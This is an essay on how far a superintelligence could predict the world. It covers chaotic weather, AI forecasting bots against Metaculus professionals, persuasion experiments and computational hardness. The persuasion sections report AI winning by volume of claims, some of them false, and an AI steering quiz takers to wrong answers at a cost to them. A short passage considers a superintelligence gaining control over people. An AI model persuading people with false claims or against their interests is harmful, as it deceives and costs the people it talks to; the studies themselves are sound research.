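A superintelligence could not predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay with any tool we know how to build. About half of the carbon-14 atoms in an old bone will decay over the next 5,700 years, but according to standard quantum mechanics, no measurement of a single atom today could show whether it will be one of them.

### Chance and ignorance

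When people can't predict something, the reason is usually their own ignorance rather than chance in the world. Before ultrasound, for example, nobody could reliably tell parents whether to expect a boy or a girl, although the baby's sex was already fixed.

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ the information available and $f(X)$ the forecast. The average squared error then has two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]=E\big[(E[Y|X]-f(X))^2\big]+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y|X)\big].$$

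The first part measures how far the forecast is from the best one possible from $X$, and better reasoning can reduce that gap to zero. The second part is the *irreducible error*, which no reasoning from $X$ could remove.

About 51% of babies are boys, so without a test the best forecast is a 51% chance of a boy, which has an irreducible error of $0.51\times0.49$, or about 0.25. A blood test in the tenth week of pregnancy is right about 99% of the time, so it cuts the error to about 0.01. An error is therefore irreducible only relative to the information someone has, and a new measurement can remove most of it. As far as physicists know, no such measurement exists for the carbon atom.

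This might suggest that better instruments will eventually make everything except quantum events predictable. Chaos is the main reason to doubt it.

### How small errors grow

Until the 19th century, physicists generally assumed that anyone who knew the present approximately could predict the future approximately, according to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*. That assumption works well for planets over many centuries, but not for the weather. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from the middle and typed 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather.

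Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a model of moving air that has only three equations. The equations contain no randomness, so the starting numbers fix everything that follows. But tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially until the two runs have nothing in common. Systems that behave like this are called *chaotic*.

The popular name, the butterfly effect, comes from a talk Lorenz gave in 1972 about whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) notes that the session organiser chose the talk's title, and that Lorenz's own example had been a sea gull.

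Pinball shows how quickly errors can grow. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty is about 240 million times larger, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper. To predict 12 more bounces, a player would have to place the ball 240 million times more precisely than the width of an atom.

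Distant objects can also make a system unpredictable. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about ideal billiard balls. The gravity of people standing near the table would make the balls' paths uncertain after six or seven collisions. For molecules in a gas, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would have the same effect after about fifty collisions.

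### The horizon formula

Suppose that a forecast starts with an error $\delta$ that doubles every $\tau$ days. After $t$ days the error is $\delta\cdot2^{t/\tau}$. If $\Delta$ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts for

$$T=\tau\log_2(\Delta/\delta).$$

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, making the initial measurements 1,000 times more accurate extends the forecast by $2\times\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. If forecasts now last ten days, predicting rain in London 60 days ahead would require measurements around the world to be about 34 million times more accurate.

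A superintelligence could reduce $\delta$ without new instruments by extracting more information from existing observations, and it could also correct mistakes in the forecasting model. But the forecast range grows only logarithmically as $\delta$ shrinks, however the reduction is achieved. This fits the history of forecasting: the useful range has grown by roughly a day per decade while computing power has grown exponentially. Heninger and Johnson guess that the steady gains come from applying exponentially more computing to a problem that gets exponentially harder.

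### When better measurements stop helping

The formula assumes that small errors double at the same rate as large ones. In the atmosphere, however, small features change faster than large ones. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) estimated that forecasters could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. Lorenz proposed that errors spread from each scale to the next larger one, and that they reach the largest scale in a finite time however small the first error is.

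It may seem odd that an endless series of steps can take a limited time. But each step down in size is shorter than the one before. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* gives a scaling argument in which an error half as large across needs only 0.63 times as long to spread to the next size up. Suppose, for illustration, that the last and slowest step takes five days. The whole series then takes

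$$5\,(1+0.63+0.63^2+\dots)=\frac{5}{1-0.63}\approx13.5\text{ days}.$$

If forecasters knew everything about the weather except details smaller than 1/32 the size of the largest patterns, they could predict it about 12.2 days ahead. If they knew every detail down to about a thousandth the size of the largest patterns, they could predict it 13.4 days ahead. No instrument would let them predict it more than 13.5 days ahead.

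Nobody has proved that real air behaves this way. *The real butterfly effect* calls it an open question for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, but finds evidence for it in simulations and weather forecasts. Lorenz's 1969 model also has a weakness. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, it describes two-dimensional flow, but the results he emphasised depend on how energy is distributed in a different kind of turbulence.

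Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue in *Butterfly effects* that a butterfly can't cause a tornado, because friction between molecules damps out such a tiny disturbance. The physicist Tim Palmer replies in *Butterfly effects* that their model is plausible but doesn't settle the matter, and that recent work suggests large air currents may be sensitive even to single molecules. The answer matters little for forecasting, because weather services don't know the details of things far larger than butterflies, such as the exact position of most clouds, and errors of that size are enough to spoil a forecast.

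### Where the two-week limit comes from

Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. The estimate goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and his colleagues found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Theory shows that predictability runs out but not how fast (Lorenz 1975), so the number has to come from models.

Later models give similar answers. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. They began with differences as large as today's uncertainty about the weather and shrank them in steps to a thousandth of that. The useful forecast lengthened steadily until the differences reached about a tenth of today's uncertainty, as the horizon formula predicts. Further reductions helped less, and the useful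 forecast levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. In their account, tiny errors scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, spread outwards in waves, and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

The exact figure depends on the region and how much error is acceptable. Other experiments suggest about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. If these models are right, better reasoning and better instruments together could add perhaps a week or two to today's forecasts.

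### Have AI weather models broken the limit?

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They started GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from the recorded weather at 732 moments in 2020. They compared each forecast with what happened and traced the errors back through the network to see how a slightly different start would have reduced them. Then they adjusted the starting weather accordingly and reran the forecast, repeating this hundreds of times.

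Vonich and Hakim tuned the starting conditions of 732 weather forecasts, which cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and reduced it in every forecast. For 61 of the forecasts, they tuned the starting conditions to match the following 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

But they could do this only because they already knew what the weather had done. Someone who has watched a pinball can adjust a simulator until its ball takes the same path, but they couldn't have used this method to predict the path before the launch. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find such starting conditions in advance.

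They do have evidence that they weren't simply forcing the model to give the right answer. The starting conditions contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather they had to reproduce. On average, the changes also strengthened a large tropical air circulation that other evidence suggests the records understate. Still, that 1.6% is roughly ten million adjustable numbers, and the target is easier to match than its size suggests because the weather at noon closely resembles the weather at six in the morning.

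Forecasts tuned only to the first 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. The tuning had kept the simulated weather close to the real weather until day 14, so the forecast could be expected to last a couple of weeks more, much as a fresh one started then would. The result therefore doesn't show that weather can be predicted a month ahead, even though the tuning used no data from after day 14.

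When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecast fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They conclude that the tuning partly corrected errors in the recorded weather and partly made up for faults in GraphCast. They also found that small errors in GraphCast double about once a day. At that rate, a 30-day forecast would need a starting error about a billion times smaller than the error acceptable on day 30.

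Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may barely affect large weather patterns. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some support for giving small scales less weight. They suggest that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts today, though that could change once forecasters make those errors much smaller.

The main reason for doubt is that AI weather models don't seem to reproduce how errors really grow. Selz and Craig repeated their experiment with six of them. In some, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones, which would mean good enough measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others, tiny errors grew quickly at first, but only because of numerical noise. In two models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig used a different type of processor.

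*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. These also struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. Both studies started all their forecasts from the same day in June 2021, so neither shows how much the results vary with the starting weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation, based on networks they trained on a toy atmosphere with a few slow variables and many fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks given the full data showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that forecasts in one-day steps is useful for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps is useful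 for only 2.0 days, and its errors grow more like those in a physics-based model.

So the models seem to forecast well partly because their training data leave out the fast processes through which errors grow. They can still learn the average effect of those processes, which is useful for forecasting. But slow error growth in an AI model is therefore weak evidence of how errors grow in the real atmosphere. Physics-based models are simulations too, and nobody can rerun the real weather with one cloud moved to check their error growth. The two-week limit could be somewhat too short, but a forecast made with hindsight can't show that.

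### A ceiling for any mind

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to answer Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could predict the whole future. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every prediction starts with some uncertainty. Instruments have limited precision, calculations involve rounding, and outside forces intrude.
2. Better instruments and methods can reduce some of this uncertainty, but not all of it. Heat and quantum effects jostle everything at small scales.
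3. In a chaotic system, the remaining uncertainty grows exponentially until it is as large as the things people care about.
4. Beyond that point, no mind can reliably predict what the system will do, however intelligent it is.

The argument seems right, and it applies to any machine. But it limits only predictions of a chaotic system's path. Heninger and Johnson themselves point out that people can often still predict the system's statistics. For instance, nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder than July.

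A casino can profit from roulette without knowing where the ball will land on any spin. If people place a million £1 bets on red at a wheel with one zero, the casino can expect to win about £27,000, give or take £1,000. A superintelligence couldn't improve much on that forecast, because the arithmetic is already nearly as good as it can get.

Weather forecasts can be useful somewhat further ahead if they predict averages. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) reports forecasts of one- and two-week averages, four to six weeks ahead, that were slightly better than a guess from the calendar date. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started. For example, a river delta might settle into any of several channels, and how often a village floods would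 depend on which one.

### Goals that don't need a long forecast

Heninger also used pinball to argue that chaos limits a player's skill. In the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a commenter objected that this doesn't follow, because we can learn little about how well someone could play a real table from an ideal one with no player. Another commenter, replying to Heninger and Johnson, pointed out that expert players keep the ball where they can control it. Heninger had said that players try to avoid the chaos, so the two sides partly agree, but they differ over how much the unpredictable part of the game limits a player who can avoid most of it. Steering a system often requires only short forecasts, corrected repeatedly.

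Other goals can be met without knowing which future will happen. Engineers building a sea wall need to know how high storms are likely to push the water over the next century, but not the date of any storm. *The Structure of Opacity* predicts that a superintelligence would be good at finding plans that work in many possible futures.

A small advantage in forecasting can also be enough to win. In June 1944 the Allies had weather reports from the Atlantic that the Germans lacked, and their forecasters predicted a short break in the storms a day or two ahead. German commanders expected the bad weather to prevent a landing, and Erwin Rommel had gone home for his wife's birthday. Neither side could have predicted that week's weather in April, but the Allies only needed a better short-range forecast than the Germans had. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly accepts that chaos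 limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson tentatively extend their argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether a whole brain amplifies tiny disturbances enough to change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence might find it hard to gain precise, long-term control over someone, because it couldn't always predict how they would respond.

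They also argue that chaos could make it much harder to copy a brain in a computer. A practical copy would have to replace each neuron with a simpler model, and if neurons amplify events at the scale of proteins or atoms, there may be no simple model that is good enough. That would matter most for predicting one person's exact thoughts. If the brain is chaotic, even two perfect copies of a person would soon start to think differently, so a copy could behave like a plausible version of that person without matching every thought.

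Even if brains are chaotic, much of what people do is easy to predict. Most commuters will take the same train tomorrow. A manipulator also doesn't need to know how each person will react. Someone who sends a fraudulent email to a million people can't predict who will fall for it, but if one in ten thousand does, there will be a hundred victims. Chaos would protect people better against a plan that depends on one person making a particular choice years from now.

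## Two disputed tests: forecasting world events and persuading people

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, but nobody has a comparable estimate for elections or wars. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high irreducible error and that human performance is "essentially near that limit." Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion, and they make a prediction about each.

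"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest." It acknowledges that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

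Scott Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he thinks they may also be right about persuasion and research. If it improves past that level, he expects it to do the same in other skills. Forecasting alone is limited evidence for either conclusion, since ceilings differ between tasks.

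### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so one forecast is rarely just right or wrong. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning scores $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$ if she wins and $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$ if she loses. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

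Suppose that the best possible forecast from the available information is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$. Over many such questions, the average score has the same two parts as any squared error:

$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term is the irreducible error. If $p$ is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 60% averages 0.22. A score of 0.21 could therefore be the best possible on hard questions and very poor on easy ones. Small differences in skill are also hard to detect. Telling these two forecasters apart would take about 660 independent questions, with the same error risk and power as in the drug trial described earlier.

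### Evidence that people are near the ceiling

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a 2010 study in which Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. For American football, the model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record, and the markets' typical error was 3% smaller. For films' box-office takings, the model used the number of screens and the volume of Google searches, and the markets' error was 6% smaller. Reeves suspects that there was little else to know, since the bettors could use anything they knew.

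The Fragile Families Challenge found that people's lives are also hard to predict. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported that 160 research teams had tried to predict six outcomes for about 4,200 American families when their children were 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in children's school grades and families' material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. The best entries did only slightly better than a standard model that used four facts about each family.

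The teams also had little data to learn from, so their poor predictions don't prove that lives are unpredictable. They could see the outcomes for only about half of the families, which left them with roughly six times as many variables as families. With so few examples, software can't easily tell real patterns from coincidences. Someone who understood families better might need fewer examples. The surveys also missed influences that came up when Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for a 2024 paper. The challenge therefore shows that 160 teams couldn't predict much from those data, but better predictions may be possible, especially with better data.

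### Alexander's reply

Alexander's main objection to the football result is that sport is designed to be unpredictable. Salary caps and drafts of new players keep the teams evenly matched, because few people would watch if the result were obvious. He also points out that the 3% looks small only in isolation, since the markets' improvement over the model was half as large as the model's improvement over a forecaster who knew which team was at home but not how good either team was.

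Goel and colleagues anticipated the first objection. They looked separately at games between a team that had mostly won and a team that had mostly lost, which made up 37% of the total. In those games, the best market's typical error was 13.0 points and the model's was 13.5, so the market still had only a small advantage.

Alexander isn't convinced, because geopolitics seems much more predictable than sport. On football, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than that of someone who always says 50%. On the forecasting website Metaculus, where most of the relevant questions are geopolitical, the professional forecasters beat the same baseline by about 0.13.

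Part of that difference comes from the choice of questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the answer to about 70% of the questions on the site's main feed is "no". Someone who said 30% every time would score 0.21, which accounts for 0.04 of the 0.13. The remaining 0.09 is still about twice the markets' advantage in football, so Alexander seems right that the football result doesn't carry over. But this gap reflects what the professionals know, and it is little evidence of how much more anyone could know. Their own score is about 0.12, and the score alone doesn't show how much of that error is irreducible.

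### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to estimate the best possible forecaster's score. He uses a scale on which the average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) score 35, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He asks how good a forecaster would be if its lead over the best humans matched some earlier advance. He calls these comparisons anchors.

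| The best possible forecaster beats the best humans by as much as... | Score | Average forecast for events that happen, when a market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| markets beat simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, beats ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess engines beat top players, judged by handicaps | 85 | 62% |

A rise in the average from 50% to 54% hides larger differences on individual questions. A forecaster could reach 54% by giving correct odds of 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half. A bet that costs 50 cents and has a 64% chance of paying a dollar would make an average profit of 28%. At 62%, the forecasts would be about 75% and 25%. Even the lowest anchor would therefore be very valuable to an investor, although most of the uncertainty would remain.

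Alexander says he guessed some of the scores with "napkin-math" and relied increasingly on AI for it. The results depend heavily on those guesses. He puts Samotsvety at 50, based on the team's own account of its record, but a reviewer suggested 40 would be more realistic. That would cut the team's lead over ordinary superforecasters from 15 points to 5. The second anchor would then fall to 45 and the third to about 55, below the first.

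The anchors also share a deeper weakness, which is that they show the size of some earlier gains, and the next gain may not be similar. Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will end up far beyond the best human forecasters, but he bases this more on his general judgement than on the anchors.

### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus has compared teams of AI forecasting systems, or bots, with teams of its professional forecasters in five seasons. In the latest comparison, from January to April 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the questions that the bots received. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts. The score is

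$$100\ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for it}},$$

averaged over the questions, with some adjustments for questions about numbers. If the bots gave 60% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots would score about −15.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
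| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots showed no clear improvement for four seasons, then nearly caught up with the professionals. The professionals were still slightly ahead in 2026, but with only 99 questions, their lead could be luck. The format may also have helped them, since they had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other.

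When Metaculus ranked individual professionals and bots on the same 99 questions, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The bot team was behind on yes-or-no questions and ahead on questions that asked for a number, though there were few of each. The type of question matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns events such as elections, and many of the questions were about other things, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver.

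Bots have also competed directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten reports that in spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. The system built around a model makes a large difference to how well a bot forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simpler bots ranked 33rd in the same Cup when compared with the 54 people who answered most of the questions. Partway through the summer Cup, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win it, and a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030.

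A start-up founder told Alexander that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Even if true, this wouldn't show that the bot forecasts better than the best people, because, as Alexander points out, a bot can check hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person might need several hours for each.

These systems are fast and cheap enough to be useful even if they never become more accurate. Alexander asked one for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within five minutes it read 212 sources and estimated 7%, for $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

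So far, AI has roughly matched a team of trained people without beating it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But AI would also have to pass through this level on its way to a much higher one. On Alexander's trend line, the bots gain 0.9 points a month on his scale, and if that continued, they would be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027.

### An experiment on persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control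 group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group.

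| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent another eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI was four points higher, even though selection, practice and coaching had brought smaller and smaller gains for the humans. A plateau in human performance is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

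The AI's advantage seems to have come from how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The people reading the claims mostly couldn't tell which were false.

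This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who say slowness is the main human limitation. But they also say speed is irrelevant to most real tasks, and it clearly mattered here. The humans might have done better with simple tools. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and a debater who could paste from a file of prepared answers could have made many more claims.

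### Donations, and whether the effects last

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, although the canvassers' figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6 pence).

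Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment made a new decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

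A single conversation with an AI therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics for long. Many conversations might do more, but these experiments didn't test that. They also didn't test persuasion by voice, in person, or by someone the listener already trusts.

### Which claim the experiments contradict

The experiments refute the claim that AI can't out-persuade trained people, at least in text. Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower claim, about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their opinion of a policy in a survey. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and many people like giving to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus.

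A 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to testing their claim. People answered quiz questions for money while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The AI was better at both, so some people earned less because they listened to it. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with a cash incentive rather than trained professionals, and the quiz takers didn't know the advice was bad. Talking someone into a choice they can see will hurt them is probably much harder. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion therefore remains largely untested.

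### What would show a ceiling, and what would show headroom

If an AI clearly beat a well-equipped team of professionals on enough geopolitical questions, using the same information, that alone would show that the professionals hadn't reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. The study wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose the AI were only as good as Alexander's lowest anchor, and gave 64% or 36% where the professionals gave 50%. About 370 independent questions would probably be enough to detect the difference, nearly four times as many as the professionals answered in spring 2026. The study would need more questions if the professionals were already confident about most of the answers.

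A ceiling is harder to establish, because someone might always find a better method later. The best evidence would be several generations of AI that kept improving at other tasks while their forecasting scores stayed near those of the best human teams. It would also help if systems built in different ways gave nearly the same probabilities, as the two systems did for colds. Agreement alone proves little, because the systems may have read the same articles. Metaculus runs its bot tournament three times a year, and Alexander expects a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

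A test of persuasion would need higher stakes and better human opponents. Researchers could give volunteers £100 and have experienced salespeople or an AI try to talk them out of the option that pays the most. If newer AI systems kept persuading more people than the salespeople did, there would be room to exceed human performance at the task Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. If every system stopped improving at about the salespeople's level, even with unlimited speed and many conversations, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be right.

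## Problems too hard to compute or to learn

Some problems stay hard even for someone who has every relevant fact. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the hypothetical example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The employee can look up every friendship, but there are far too many groups of 300 to check, and nobody knows a method that is much faster than trying them all.

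### Exponential growth

Suppose a puzzle has $n$ on/off switches and the only way to solve it is to try every setting. Each extra switch doubles the work, so the search takes $2^n$ steps. A computer that does $10^{18}$ steps per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, could try every setting of 84 switches in a year.

A computer ten billion times faster could handle only $\log_2 10^{10}$, or about 33, more switches in the same time. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends continued, the computing power available for AI would grow about ten-billion-fold in ten years, counting better algorithms as well as more and better chips. That decade of progress would take the machine from 84 switches to 117. If the work grew with the square of the number of switches instead, the same progress would let it handle 100,000 times as many.

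### Questions that no program can always answer

Some problems would defeat even a computer with unlimited time. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it $H$.
2. A programmer could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own code and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts. If $H$ predicts that $D$ will stop, $D$ runs for ever, and if $H$ predicts that $D$ will run for ever, $D$ stops.
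3. Either way $H$ is wrong about $D$, so $H$ can't exist.

Mathematicians call such problems *undecidable*. The proof applies to a superintelligence as much as to any other program, but it rules out only a method that works in every case. In 2024 an online collaboration settled, for every Turing machine (a very simple kind of computer) with two symbols and five internal states, whether it stops when started with a blank memory. Each one either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. For machines with several hundred states, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle every case. A superintelligence could probably settle many cases that people can't, but nobody knows how many.

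### Problems that are hard as far as anyone knows

The Facebook problem is decidable, because a computer could eventually solve it by checking every possible group of 300 people. A proposed answer is also easy to check, since 300 names make only 44,850 pairs to look up. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" can be checked quickly in this way, and *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

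A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems in NP would give a fast method for all of them. These problems include finding a large group of people who are all friends with each other, colouring a map with three colours, and deciding whether a salesman can visit a list of cities within a given distance. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as these.

Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. In December 2026, Computational Complexity told readers not to expect AI to settle this question, known as "P versus NP", soon. Much of the world's encryption also depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that US agencies and eight large technology companies have urged a rapid switch to new kinds of encryption, though the reason wasn't yet clear.

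AI has recently made progress on a related question. The *determinant* of a two-by-two table of numbers is $ad-bc$, and computers can calculate it quickly even for large tables. Changing every minus sign to a plus gives the *permanent*, $ad+bc$, which seems far harder to compute for large tables. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no short series of additions and multiplications could compute the permanent of a large table. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of this on 23 November. They show that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size $n$. The best known method takes about $2^n$ steps. A computer has checked Anthropic's proof, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's statement that no human mathematician had checked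 it.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any setting of $n$ switches obeys every rule in a list, where each rule mentions at most three switches. A rule might require, for example, that switch 4 or switch 7 be on unless switch 9 is off. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it precisely as the claim that, for some constant $c>0$, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle of length $L$ in $2^{cn}L^{O(1)}$ steps. Roughly, this means any method takes at least as long as trying every setting of some fixed fraction of the switches.

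On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a faster algorithm. It takes

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, and for large enough $n$ that exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$.

One of OpenAI's two methods changes the puzzle gradually until it splits into parts that can be counted separately. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate it with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The method then replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of switches 2 and 3, where $T$ is the share of switch 3. The count becomes $5-2T$. At $T=1$ the second rule involves only switch 3, so the rules no longer share a switch, and multiplying their separate counts gives $3\times1=3$. From that value and the slope of the line, the algorithm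 can recover the count at $T=0$, which is 5. In a large puzzle the line becomes a curve, and most of the work goes into finding its slopes.

The exponential time hypothesis is probably false, but experts haven't finished checking the refutation. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a computer has verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result that would still refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their warning that taking part does not certify the result. In November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treated the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still said that the two companies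 "claim" to refute it.

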